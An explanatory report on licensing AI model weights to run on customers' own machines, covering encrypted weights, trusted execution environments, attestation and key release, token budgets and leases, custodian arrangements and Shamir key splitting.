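# Licensing AI models through custodian-held keys, compute budgets and remote revocation

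## Why owners want to lock weights that run on other people's machines

The AI models behind today's chatbots consist mostly of weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training and later uses to turn a question into an answer. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights, or even a few trillion. Anyone with a readable copy of the weights can run and alter the model, so most developers of the strongest models keep the weights on servers they control and sell access over the internet.

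Some customers cannot or will not send their data to those servers. A developer can serve these customers by delivering encrypted weights to machines on their premises, under a licence that the machines enforce.

### Three ways to supply a model

In a hosted service, the weights stay in the model owner's data centre or with a cloud company the owner trusts. The customer sends prompts over the network and usually pays by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. The owner can raise the price, refuse a customer or withdraw the model at any time. The customer must trust the service with whatever the prompts contain.

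Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, uses "open weights" to mean trained weights that third parties can download, run and adapt. These users keep their data in-house and nobody can switch off their model, but the owner gives up control of the copy, including its safety. Gomes cites a finding by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, that a few dozen training examples can remove a model's safeguards within minutes.

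The remaining option is a private copy, where the owner delivers the weights to one customer's site without publishing them. This is recent for the strongest models. In 2025, TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* described Google's model as the first proprietary frontier model that customers would be able to run on their own premises. Anthropic and OpenAI did not offer this for their latest models at the time. By December 2026, both offered it through Amazon Web Services (AWS), according to Business Quarter's *AWS expands on-premises enterprise AI capabilities* (2026).

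These products differ in who runs the machine. Under the AWS arrangement, the customer supplies floor space and power, and AWS installs and operates the equipment (Amazon, *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations expand*, 2026). Business Quarter adds that the site stays connected to an AWS region for management, though prompts and answers remain on the premises. This is close to a hosted service located on the customer's premises. Google sells one version on hardware it supplies, with no outside connection, and another in which it manages the software on hardware the customer owns (Sambi, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*, 2026). Protecting the weights is hardest for their owner when the customer both owns and administers the machine.

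An owner could send such a customer the weights in readable form, under a contract that forbids retraining, limits the number of users and ends on a fixed date. But the customer could copy the files in an afternoon without the owner noticing, and the owner could sue only if it found out. Pogorelec (2026) writes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that once the weights leave the builder's data centre, the builder has no technical way to enforce the contract.

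Encrypting the files in transit does not solve this, because the model has to be decrypted to run. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, explains that inference (running a trained model to get an answer) consists of arithmetic on the weights themselves, so it needs full access to them. Methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist, but according to the paper they were not yet fast or scalable enough for AI inference.

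### Customers who want the model in-house

The most common reason is regulated data. Amazon points to public bodies, highly regulated industries and organisations in countries whose laws require certain data to stay on site. Poolside, a developer that sells models for such sites, lists defence, intelligence, finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure, where some networks have no outside connection. The Turkish bank Akbank, for example, has to follow local rules on where its data resides. Wheatley (2026), in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*, writes that Akbank is already using Claude, Anthropic's model, on its premises. Amazon's announcement of the same day lists the bank only among organisations "looking to" do so, which is probably the safer reading.

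Companies also distrust hosted services for reasons other than legal requirements. In September 2026, *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns* (Haslam, 2026) relayed a report that large technology companies had limited their use of advanced models for fear of exposing intellectual property.

Governments also want national control. Gomes cites Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), who found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of them with the graphics processors (GPUs) that AI models need. A government elsewhere that wants a hosted model has to send its data abroad. Running a locked copy domestically keeps the data in the country, but it does not bring the independence that Gomes values in open weights, since a foreign company may still decide whether the model keeps running.

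Cost is another reason customers want to run models on their own hardware. Bacudo (2026) notes in *Farsight & Ornn bring AI compute in-house for banks* that banks relying on a few hosted providers are exposed to those providers' prices, capacity limits and product decisions. Constellation Research reports in *Dell Technologies courts on-premises AI workloads from workstation to data center* that token bills are running higher than companies had expected. Much of the evidence for this demand comes from firms that sell the equipment. The saving also depends on the licence, because a customer that buys its own servers to avoid metered use gains less if the licence also meters use.

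### The parties and what each fears

Five parties matter in a locked licence, though one organisation can fill more than one role.

| Party | What it brings | What it fears |
|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The weights and the licence terms | Copying, retraining or resale of the weights; use beyond the agreed amount |
| Custodian | The decryption key, and the decision to release it under agreed rules | Giving the key to a machine that only appears to be sound; pressure from either side to bend the rules |
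| Licensee | The machines, the site and the fee | Prompts leaking to the owner; a sudden cut-off; a price rise it cannot refuse |
| End user | The questions, often with private data in them | Exposure of that data; loss of a service on which they rely |
| Chip maker | The processor and the secret signing key inside it | A flaw or a leaked key that makes its chips' evidence worthless |

The custodian may be the owner itself or a third party. Fortanix (2026), for example, sells key management for this purpose.

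The owner and the licensee each have reason to distrust a weight-loading program built by the other. The owner's program might copy the licensee's prompts and send them out, and the licensee's program might do the same with the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend that the parties be able to inspect the source code and check that the finished program was built from it.

### Encryption, signatures and protected memory

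Encryption uses a key, a long secret number, to turn a file into what looks like random data. The file is useless without the key. Companies have for years encrypted data on disk and as it crosses a network. But Kerner (2026) points out in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* that this protection disappears when a model processes a prompt, because the prompt is then unencrypted in memory. The model's weights are also unencrypted in memory at that point, and anyone with full control of an ordinary server can read its memory.

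A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to close this gap. It is a part of a processor that encrypts its own memory and shields it from the machine's administrator. The operating system cannot read that memory, and ordinary debugging tools do not work inside it. The industry calls this confidential computing. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes applying it to models, so that the weights become readable only inside the protected memory. Large models do most of their arithmetic on GPUs, so the protection has to cover those chips too.

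The custodian, which may be far away, still needs to know that a TEE is really there and what is running in it. It can check this using digital signatures. A signer has two linked keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it shares. Anyone with the public key can check that the private key signed a message and that the message hasn't changed since. According to the Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), a signature "ties the identity of the author to the contents". Strictly, it shows which key signed, not who was holding the key. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature therefore looks the same if an attacker has extracted the key from the hardware.

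Attestation is signed evidence from a chip that identifies the hardware and the software running on it. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key rooted in the hardware. The fingerprint changes if anyone alters the program, so the custodian compares it with that of the approved version.

A dishonest licensee could record good evidence one day, change the software the next, and send the old recording. To prevent this, the key broker, the service that checks the evidence and hands over the key, first sends a nonce, a number used once, and accepts only evidence that includes it. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, part of the chip maker's guide to such deployments, ties the evidence from the main processor, the GPU and the software to a single nonce.

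The locks on licensed weights have to hold against the licensee, who owns the machine, employs its administrators and can physically open it. In most computer security, by contrast, the machine's owner sets the locks and outsiders try to break them. Sellers of films, music and games also had to restrict their own customers, and they used digital rights management (DRM), the technical locks that limit what a buyer can do with a copy.

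The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body that Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote, aims to "reduce", rather than eliminate, the ability of a platform's "owner/operator/pwner" to access what is inside a TEE ("pwner" is slang for an intruder who has taken over). Researchers have documented physical attacks on the chips that provide TEEs.

### A bank's licence from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a bank wants a strong model to help its fraud analysts, but the law forbids it to send customer records outside its own data centre. A developer agrees to license a model to the bank for 90 days at a time, with a cap of 3 billion tokens per period. An independent company acts as custodian.

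The bank first receives the encrypted weights and stores them on its own disks, where they are unreadable without the key. On day 1 the bank starts the approved program inside a TEE. The custodian's key broker sends a nonce and receives signed evidence that includes it. After checking that the hardware and software match the agreed policy, the broker releases the key to that program alone. The program decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the analysts start work. The bank's administrators cannot read the weights, and the developer cannot read the prompts.

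The program counts the tokens the analysts use. They use 35 million a day, so after 60 days they have used 2.1 billion, and at that rate the cap would stop them on day 86. The bank moves some overnight summaries to a small open-weight model, which cuts use to 29 million tokens a day and leaves 30 million unused at day 90.

The developer agrees to renew the permission before it lapses on day 90. The custodian checks the machine again with a new nonce and grants another 90 days and another 3 billion tokens. During the second period the two companies disagree about the fee, and the developer declines to renew again. On day 180 the program erases the key and the readable weights from memory and stops. The bank still has the encrypted file, but when an administrator restarts the server, the program requests the key and the custodian refuses.

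The developer controls the bank's use of the model in three ways. Key release determines whether the model can start and on which machine. A compute budget, in this case a cap in tokens, limits how much work the bank can get out of the model. The bank also holds a lease, a permission that expires at a set time, and the developer can end the arrangement by not renewing it. Some licences also allow revocation before the lease expires.

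The last lever, the custodian's refusal, works only indirectly. On day 179 the running program already had the key, and a refusal could not take it back. The model stopped because the program, on the bank's own machine, tracked the date and enforced the deadline. If the bank had given the program a false date, or had extracted the key on day 40, the refusal on day 180 would not have stopped the model. The token count, too, was only as reliable as the program's record of the tokens it had already used.

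The lock does not replace the contract. The custodian follows rules that people must first agree on, such as whether the developer was entitled to refuse renewal over a fee and how much notice it owed the bank. Fortanix advertises "cryptographic guarantees, not contractual ones", which fairly describes how a key reaches a machine, but encryption cannot settle these questions.

### A licence on a model and a licence on a chip

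Proposals to license AI chips use much of the same technology as the bank's arrangement and are easy to confuse with it. A model licence covers one set of weights, while a chip licence covers the processor, whatever model it runs, and is more likely to come from a government or chip maker than from a model developer. The chip-level controls that Gomes surveys include limits on computing by workloads without attestation, and location checks meant to detect chips moved in breach of export rules.

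On day 181, the bank's model licence is over, but its servers still work, and it can load a competitor's model or an open one the same morning. If a licence on the chips had lapsed instead, the servers might not run any large model, including one that the bank had trained. A valid chip licence would do little for the developer, because a licensed chip can run a stolen copy of the weights as readily as a lawful one.

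## How a key is released to a machine the owner does not control

The custodian may never visit the bank's data centre. It has to decide whether to release the key based on messages sent over the bank's network from a machine the bank could have altered. NVIDIA, Pattern Labs and Anthropic, and the confidential computing company OPAQUE have each published a design for this exchange. The designs share most steps, but NVIDIA's differs from Pattern Labs and Anthropic's on how much source code the parties need to see and where the key service may run.

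### Preparing the weights and the program

The model owner first builds the program that will load and run the model. In one version of NVIDIA's design, this program is a complete virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system that runs on the licensee's physical computer. The licensee will have a copy of the program and can inspect its contents, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that it must contain none of the owner's secrets.

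The owner then computes the program's fingerprint, called a measurement, and adds it to a list of approved values. The list also covers the expected firmware (the low-level software built into the hardware) and the state of the GPUs. In NVIDIA's version of the design for containers (a lighter way to package programs), the software supplier and the machine's operator register these values. The operator may be the licensee, so whoever keeps the list should check the entries.

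Next the owner encrypts the weights, commonly using two keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays inside the key service, encrypts the data key. The owner can then send the encrypted data key with the weights, and the licensee's machine sends it to the key service when it needs it decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with one key, because a single leak could expose them all. An owner with 40 licensees would do better to encrypt a separate copy for each, with its own key.

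A measurement identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. Imran Siddique, an OPAQUE executive, makes this point in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* (2026). An approved program with a function that exports the weights will still pass attestation.

The parties must therefore settle what the program does before they approve it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want all parties to see the source code, and suggest several ways to check that the finished program matches it. Most directly, each party can build the program separately and compare its result with the published one. If the build process does not give identical results each time, analysts can use special tools to compare the finished program with the source code, or the parties can adopt a program that an outside organisation has built and checked.

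NVIDIA asks for less in its *Trust & Threat Model*, which says the parties can usually agree on signed builds, permitted network connections and logging rules without unrestricted access to each other's code. It reserves source review for deployments that need high assurance. This suits an owner that regards its serving software as a trade secret. But a bank that accepts the software without reviewing its source can't rule out that it copies prompts, and has to rely on blocking any network connection through which the copies could leave.

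### The exchange between the machine and the key broker

The bank's administrators switch a server's processor and GPUs into confidential mode, then start the program on that server. The processor records the program's measurement. Inside the TEE, the program generates a new pair of transport keys for this launch only, and the private key never leaves protected memory. The program then requests a nonce from the key broker.

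The processor signs a record that contains the program's measurement, the nonce and the public transport key. The GPU adds its own signed evidence, tied to the same nonce. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, the GPU signs with a private key that the company fuses into the chip during manufacture and never exposes to software. According to Intel, evidence from the GPU alone would be weaker because the GPU relies on the processor's TEE to establish trust in it and manage the data that passes between them.

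A verifier, which may be part of the key broker or a separate service, then examines the evidence. The table lists the checks from the three designs and the attack each check is meant to stop.

| Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The signing certificates lead back to the chip maker | A program imitating a chip and signing invented evidence |
| The chip maker has not withdrawn those certificates | Use of a chip whose signing key is known to have leaked |
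| The evidence contains the current nonce | Replay of good evidence recorded on an earlier day |
| The program's measurement is on the approved list | An altered program that writes the readable weights to disk |
| The firmware and launch settings match the policy | An approved program running on a platform that undermines it |
| Debugging is off and the GPU is in confidential mode | An administrator reading the weights with diagnostic tools |
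| The signed evidence includes the transport key | One machine passing off another machine's evidence as its own |

To illustrate the last check, suppose the bank runs the approved program on one server and a weight-copying program on another. The copying program requests a nonce, passes it to the first server, collects valid evidence and forwards this to the broker. The certificates, nonce and measurement are all valid. But the broker encrypts the model key with the transport key in the evidence, and only the first server has the private key needed to decrypt it, so the copying program cannot read the message it receives.

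When the honest server receives the message, its program recovers the model key and decrypts the weights inside protected memory. The weights must then travel to the GPU over a connection that the bank's administrators could tap. According to Red Hat, the processor's TEE encrypts the weights again before sending them, and the GPU decrypts them in a region of its memory that hardware firewalls isolate from the rest of the machine. The program then starts accepting prompts.

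### Keeping the approved list current

If any of the evidence fails to match, the broker must withhold the key. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* calls this failing closed. Withholding the key protects the owner, but it also makes routine maintenance riskier for the licensee. If the bank updates its server's firmware on a Saturday and restarts, and nobody has approved the new version, the fraud analysts can't use the model on Monday.

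Leaving old versions on the list is dangerous too. Suppose the owner finds a flaw in the January version of its program that lets an attacker run code inside the TEE, and issues a repaired version in March. The January version still produces genuine evidence with a measurement on the list, so a licensee that kept a copy could start it, obtain the key and use the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). The owner can prevent it by removing the old measurement from the list, but every licensee then has to move to the new version before its next restart.

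The broker also depends on information from the chip makers. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes an attestation service that can pass GPU evidence to NVIDIA's online verifier. A site with no outside connection cannot use that verifier, and NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* says such sites should store the GPU reference values in advance. However, a stored list of withdrawn certificates would not cover a chip whose key leaked after the list was saved, so an isolated site needs some way to bring in updates by hand.

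According to NVIDIA, attestation typically happens once, at start-up. The evidence describes the machine at that moment, so the custodian would miss a later change unless it asked for new evidence.

### The division of roles in NVIDIA's architecture

NVIDIA has described the whole arrangement in a reference architecture, a blueprint other companies can build from. It has two editions. NVIDIA last updated the one for virtual machines in June 2026. The one for containers relies on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many servers. Both divide the work so that nobody who administers the servers also controls the key.

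| Role in NVIDIA's architecture | Controls | Should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (the model owner) | The weights, the program and the conditions for releasing the key | Access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data or logs |
| Enterprise data owner (the licensee) | Which data goes in, who may use the model, what the logs keep | The key or readable weights |
| Platform operator (the licensee or a hosting company) | The servers, firmware, network and power | The key, readable weights or the contents of protected memory |
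| Confidential-computing software provider | The tools that measure the program and collect evidence | Keys in live use, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority (the custodian) | The approved values, the verifier's rules and the key service | Administrative access to the servers, by default |

To get the readable weights, a bank administrator would need help from someone at the key-release authority, or a flaw in the hardware or the program. Someone at the authority would need a machine on which to open the encrypted file. This separation is weaker if one organisation fills both roles.

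The security of key release also depends on where the key service runs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places. A key service from the cloud company that hosts the model is the most convenient, but an attacker who took over the owner's administrator account could edit the release policy and decrypt the weights. Running the service on the owner's own machine removes that risk, but the owner then has to secure the connection and write code that checks attestation correctly. A key service inside the TEE would keep the key from leaving protected memory, but it is difficult to build, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage.

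In NVIDIA's version for virtual machines, the model provider loads the keys into a key service on the premises. Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue in their paper that only the owner should control the key service, because whoever hosts it can technically decrypt the weights if only software rules prevent it. A bank that licensed the model and ran the key service could bypass the TEE and take the key directly. NVIDIA gives the service to a separate authority, and its architecture also allows for hardware security modules, which are tamper-resistant devices for storing keys. In the version built with Fortanix, NVIDIA specifies that the model provider controls the key policy even though the customer controls the infrastructure.

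### What NVIDIA says the architecture does not cover

The threat model in NVIDIA's architecture covers an administrator who reads memory, copies files from disk, searches the usual places where servers store keys, or attaches ordinary debugging tools. It does not cover:

- a malicious program supplied by the model provider
- flaws in the code that runs the model
- an application that logs prompts
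- a compromised administrator at the attestation or key service
- side channels, meaning clues such as timing that leak from a running chip
- physical attack

Physical attack is probably the most serious gap for the model owner, because the licensee keeps the server in its own building. The research organisation RAND has defined security levels for model weights, the two highest of which are meant for models whose theft would be dangerous. As summarised by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the requirements for those two levels include a TEE protected against physical attack and an encryption key generated and stored inside the TEE. NVIDIA says its architecture does not protect against physical attack, and its on-premises key service does not meet the key requirement. This setup may be good enough for a fraud-detection model whose theft would cost the owner money, but a model that could help someone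 build a weapon would need stronger protection.

The licensee has reason to worry about the malicious program. Memory encryption hides the program's activity from the bank as well as the weights, so the bank's staff can't see what happens to a prompt after it goes in. NVIDIA lets the customer control outgoing connections, which limits what the program could send, but some channels must stay open, including the one to the key service.

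The operator can also switch the machine off at any time. The container edition of NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* states that the operator can delete the running program, block its network or refuse to start it. These actions do not expose the weights, but if a licensee rents its servers, the hosting company can stop the model even while the licence is valid.

### OPAQUE's signed release conditions

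NVIDIA leaves the release conditions in the settings of the verifier and key service. OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a pre-1.0 open specification released in September 2026, puts them in a file that accompanies the model. According to the Agentic AI Foundation article, the manifest identifies the exact weights, lists the approved measurements and specifies the hardware evidence the broker must require. The model's builder and the custodian both sign it.

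Signatures alone would not be enough, because a licensee could write a lenient manifest, sign it with its own keys and present it to the broker. The broker must therefore be set up in advance to enforce a specific manifest. The conditions are in a readable file, so a reviewer can check exactly what the builder and custodian approved. The licensee is not one of the required signatories, so a licensee such as a bank must secure any say over new conditions in the contract.

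OPAQUE told Pogorelec that it had run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, and separately on AMD and Intel confidential servers in Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. It also said that two independent builds of its software had produced identical output across 5,948 files. These are the company's own results. The cloud tests show that the exchange can work with real chips, but they are weaker evidence that it would resist a hostile owner, because a cloud company has less reason to attack its own servers than a licensee that wants a free copy of the model.

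The public demonstration doesn't use real chips. Pogorelec found that it runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. Siddique's article in the Agentic AI Foundation's blog reports that, in such a run, the broker released the key for the approved measurement but refused a changed one, giving the reason that the value was not on the accepted list. This confirms that the broker's comparison of measurements works as written.

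OPAQUE also publishes 91 conformance tests that other developers can use to check whether their software follows the specification. They cover the signatures on the manifest, the decision to release the key, the handling of the key afterwards and the tracking of models derived from the original. Pogorelec reports 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests across four levels. All 91 pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic check of GPU evidence. Siddique calls the result a self-test, not independent certification. A developer would still have to test the hardware on the machine it plans to use.

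### Binding weights to a personal device

These designs assume a server with a confidential GPU and a broker that responds at each launch. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (Vinjam and Narukulla, 2025) proposes a simpler design for laptops and office workstations. The device registers once with the model vendor's licensing server and sends evidence from its security hardware. The server checks the evidence and returns a licence token containing the key that decrypts the model weights. This key is itself encrypted so that only that device can decrypt it. Someone who copies both the weights and the token to another laptop still cannot use the model, because the second laptop cannot decrypt the key.

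The token stays on the device, which would let the model start without a connection. But the vendor then does not approve each launch, and it cannot revoke permission unless the token expires or the device has to check in.

A bigger weakness is that the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), one of several kinds of security hardware the proposal accepts, does not protect the weights after the device opens the key. A TPM is a small chip, found in many business laptops, that stores keys and signs evidence. It does not encrypt the computer's main memory. Vinjam and Narukulla put the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model at 38 gigabytes after compression, far more than a TPM could hold, so the weights would have to sit in ordinary memory while the model runs. The proposal keeps them off the disk, but a determined owner could read them from memory. The proposal would still stop casual copying between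 devices, which may be all that the vendor of a cheap model needs.

### How much speed the protection costs

Encrypting data on its way to the GPU takes time, and so does the extra work each time the processor sends the GPU a task. NVIDIA measured the loss in output per GPU by running the open-weight model Qwen3.5-397B, in an 8-bit format, with the protection on and off. The tests used an HGX B300, a server platform with NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and every answer was 1,024 tokens long.

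| Requests at once | Loss with 1,024-token prompts | Loss with 8,192-token prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0% | 3.5% |
| 8 | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| 16 | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| 32 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 64 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| 128 | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 256 | 4.6% | 3.6% |

Performance fell by 2% or less in only two of the 14 settings, although NVIDIA claims 98% of normal performance in its headline. The average loss was 4.9% with the shorter prompts and 2.8% with the longer ones. NVIDIA explains that small tasks lose more because handing over each task adds a fixed overhead, which is a larger share of the total when the task is small.

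These losses are small enough that speed is unlikely to decide whether a customer accepts the lock. In the worst setting, a licensee that needed 100 GPUs without the protection would need about 108 with it. However, the result covers one model on one type of server, and NVIDIA, which sells the chips, did the measuring. NVIDIA also used changes to the serving software that recover some of the lost speed, so a licensee with an older version might see a larger drop. The table omits the wait before the first token, although NVIDIA says it measured it.

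### Working products and announcements

NVIDIA and Fortanix have tested their version on real servers. NVIDIA says each was a Dell PowerEdge XE7745 with two AMD processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 GPUs. The eight GPUs have about 760 gibibytes of memory in total, too little for a model with a trillion weights stored at one byte each, which would need about 930 gibibytes. NVIDIA also lists gaps to fill before production use. For example, the standard host packages in Ubuntu 24.04, a common version of Linux, lack full support for the AMD and Intel TEEs, so an operator has to install special builds or move to a newer release.

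NVIDIA's *Release Notes* list the container edition as generally available, meaning that NVIDIA considers it ready for customers. According to NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, the release does not cover running backup copies of the key broker or connecting an external key-management system, which leaves both to the operator. Without a backup, a broker failure would prevent any licensed machine from restarting until someone repaired the broker.

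Other projects are at an earlier stage. In October 2025, Red Hat described its work with Tinfoil, an open-source confidential AI project, as technology under development and did not promise a supported product. In November 2026, Rafay Systems' *Rafay and Fortanix Help Neoclouds, Sovereign AI Clouds and Enterprises Deliver Confidential* (2026) announced a joint product for companies that rent out GPUs, national AI clouds and large businesses. A product launch doesn't show that a model owner has trusted the product with valuable weights.

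The closest evidence of a deployment is a statement in NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* that Dell and the AI developer SpaceXAI "use" confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. The statement does not name a customer or specify who administers the machines. Anthropic's arrangement with AWS does not test whether the protection would withstand a licensee with administrator access, because AWS operates the equipment.

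## Who holds the key

In the bank's licence, an independent company holds the key. NVIDIA's architecture also uses a separate authority, while Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the owner to control the key service. The choice matters because a custodian could release the key when the agreed rules forbid it, which may let someone copy the weights, or withhold it when the rules require release, which leaves the licensee without a model.

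### Four custody arrangements

| Custodian | Who can release the key wrongly | Who can withhold it wrongly | If the custodian fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model owner | The owner's staff, or an intruder in its systems | The owner, for example in a dispute over fees | Servers cannot restart unless someone takes over the owner's key service |
| Commercial key-management firm | The firm's staff, an intruder, or anyone who controls the owner's account | The owner, by changing the release policy; the firm, through an outage | The owner restores a backup key or sends newly encrypted weights |
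| Independent escrow agent | The agent's staff, an intruder, or an agent misled about the facts | The agent, by misreading the contract or giving in to pressure | A successor named in the contract takes over, or the owner sends newly encrypted weights |
| Quorum (any t of n custodians) | Any t members acting together | Any n − t + 1 members acting together | Service continues as long as t members remain |

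The owner already has the readable weights, so letting it hold the key exposes them to nobody new. Each outside custodian is another organisation from which the key could leak. An owner that cared only about secrecy would therefore keep the key. The reason to use an outsider is the licensee's fear that the owner will wrongfully refuse to release the key, and an outsider helps with that only if it can release the key against the owner's wishes.

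A commercial key-management firm usually can't act independently of the model's owner, because the owner is its client and sets the release policy. The firm brings specialist staff and equipment, but keeping many clients' keys in one place makes it a better target. *Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) recalls that in 2011 thieves took the seed keys for login tokens sold by the security company RSA. A seed key is a starting value from which a system generates other keys, so one break-in at a supplier put its customers' logins at risk.

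An independent escrow agent has duties to both sides. It can check measurements and dates automatically, but it can't resolve a fee dispute like the bank's on day 180 that way. To decide who was right, the agent would need lawyers and several weeks, while the fraud analysts sat idle. The contract could require the agent to keep renewing the lease until someone else settles the dispute.

Losing the key is less serious than leaking it if the owner is still in business. The owner can re-encrypt the weights under a new key and deliver them again, so the licensee loses access only temporarily. Losing the signing keys for chip licences can be more serious. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop working without fresh signed licences, and notes that an attacker who destroyed every signing key would disable the chips for good. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted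 backups in several places, although each backup is another copy to guard.

### Hardware security modules

A careful custodian keeps the master key in a hardware security module (HSM) rather than in a file on an ordinary server. An HSM is a separate device that generates keys internally and uses them on request without revealing them. The key broker sends the HSM the encrypted data key, and the HSM decrypts it and can re-encrypt it for the licensee's TEE. Staff who run the broker never see the master key. Many HSMs also erase their keys if someone opens the case.

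The HSM cannot verify that a request is legitimate. An intruder who takes over the broker can't extract the master key but can use the HSM to decrypt data keys with it. A few minutes of this may be enough to compromise model weights, because one decrypted data key permanently unlocks that licensee's copy. Using separate keys for each licensee limits the damage, much like Petrie's suggestion to use separate signing keys for different batches of chips.

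*AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, would extend the idea from keys to whole models. Its "secure weight module" would hold the weights and do the computing inside one tamper-resistant boundary. Today's HSMs are built for keys of a few dozen bytes, while a large model takes up hundreds of gigabytes.

### Splitting a key with Shamir's scheme

A quorum relies on a threshold scheme, which splits a key among n parties so that any t of them can use it but fewer cannot. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the best-known method in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while infinitely many lines pass through a single point.

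Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three custodians should be able to recover it. The owner picks a random slope, here 3, and writes

f(x) = 7 + 3x mod 17.

"Mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The custodians receive f(1) = 10, f(2) = 13 and f(3) = 16. A fourth custodian would receive 2, the remainder when 19 is divided by 17. The secret is f(0), which nobody receives.

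If custodians 1 and 3 cooperate, they see that the value rises from 10 to 16 in two steps, so the slope is 3. One step back from 10 gives 7. For any two shares (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the general rule is

secret = (x₂y₁ − x₁y₂) / (x₂ − x₁) mod 17.

Custodians 2 and 3 get (3 × 13 − 2 × 16) / 1 = 7 as well.

From its own share, custodian 1 knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 10, mod 17. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 10, 7 with a slope of 3, or 16 with a slope of 11. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the owner chose the slope at random, so the share reveals nothing about the secret. This requires working with remainders, because with ordinary positive numbers a share of 10 would show that the secret was below 10.

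Real schemes replace 17 with a prime number larger than any possible key, typically at least 256 bits long. To require t shares, the owner uses a curve with t − 1 random coefficients instead of a line. Papers don't all define t the same way. In *Thetacrypt* (2025), a paper on software for such schemes, t is the largest number of parties who can combine their shares without learning anything about the key, so using the key takes t + 1 parties.

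### How many custodians to require

A higher threshold makes wrongful release harder and lockout more likely. To see by how much, suppose that each custodian has a 5% chance of being compromised during the licence and a 10% chance of being unreachable when the bank needs to restart its server. Suppose also that these events are independent. With five custodians and a threshold of three, an attacker needs at least three of them, and a lockout needs at least three to be unreachable:

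wrongful release = 10(0.05)³(0.95)² + 5(0.05)⁴(0.95) + (0.05)⁵ ≈ 0.12%

lockout = 10(0.10)³(0.90)² + 5(0.10)⁴(0.90) + (0.10)⁵ ≈ 0.86%

There are 10 ways to choose three custodians out of five and 5 ways to choose four. The same method gives the other rows below.

| Scheme | Wrongful release | Lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One custodian | 5% | 10% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 19% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.86% |
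| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 8.1% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring every custodian's consent keeps the key very secret but makes it less likely to be available when needed. The 3-of-5 scheme is better than a single custodian for both secrecy and availability, which is why quorums are appealing.

The figures depend heavily on the custodians being independent, which is unlikely in practice. They may buy the same HSM, run the same key-broker software, rent servers from the same cloud company or fall under the same court's jurisdiction. Even a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all five custodians at once raises the chance of wrongful release in the 3-of-5 scheme from 0.12% to about 1.1%.

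A quorum protects against a bad custodian much better than against false attestation evidence, because every custodian relies on that evidence to judge the licensee's machine. If the licensee has extracted a chip's signing key and can forge the evidence, five honest, careful custodians may all check it and approve.

### Using a key without putting it back together

In the basic form of Shamir's scheme, one machine collects enough shares and computes the key. That machine then holds the whole key, so there is again a single point of failure, however many custodians hold shares.

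Threshold decryption avoids this on the custodians' side. Each custodian uses its share to compute a partial result, and a combiner merges the partial results into the decrypted message without ever holding the private key. According to *Thetacrypt*, the US standards agency NIST is standardising such methods. The private key need not exist in one place even when it is created. In *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026), three sites take turns contributing to a joint public key, and each keeps its own secret share. All three must take part in every decryption, so losing one share makes the data unreadable.

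For a licensed model, these methods protect the master key but not the weights after release. The program in the bank's TEE still needs the data key to decrypt the weights, so an attacker who can read the TEE's protected memory doesn't need to compromise any custodian.

### Sharing control of a model

The quorum described so far controls only the licensee's copy. The owner has a readable copy and can run it without asking anyone. Some partnerships would want the quorum to control the owner's use too. Bluemke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, give the example of organisations that pool data, computers or researchers to build a model and want to share the profits. They add that a single firm might prove it is following a rule by giving an outside party a share of control.

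Rivals could also give each other some control over how they use a technology. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives the example of two institutes that do this because one worries about the risks the other might take with a new AI technology. The simplest version is a program that runs only after several people enter their passwords. But this protects little if one party can copy the weights and run them in a program without the password check.

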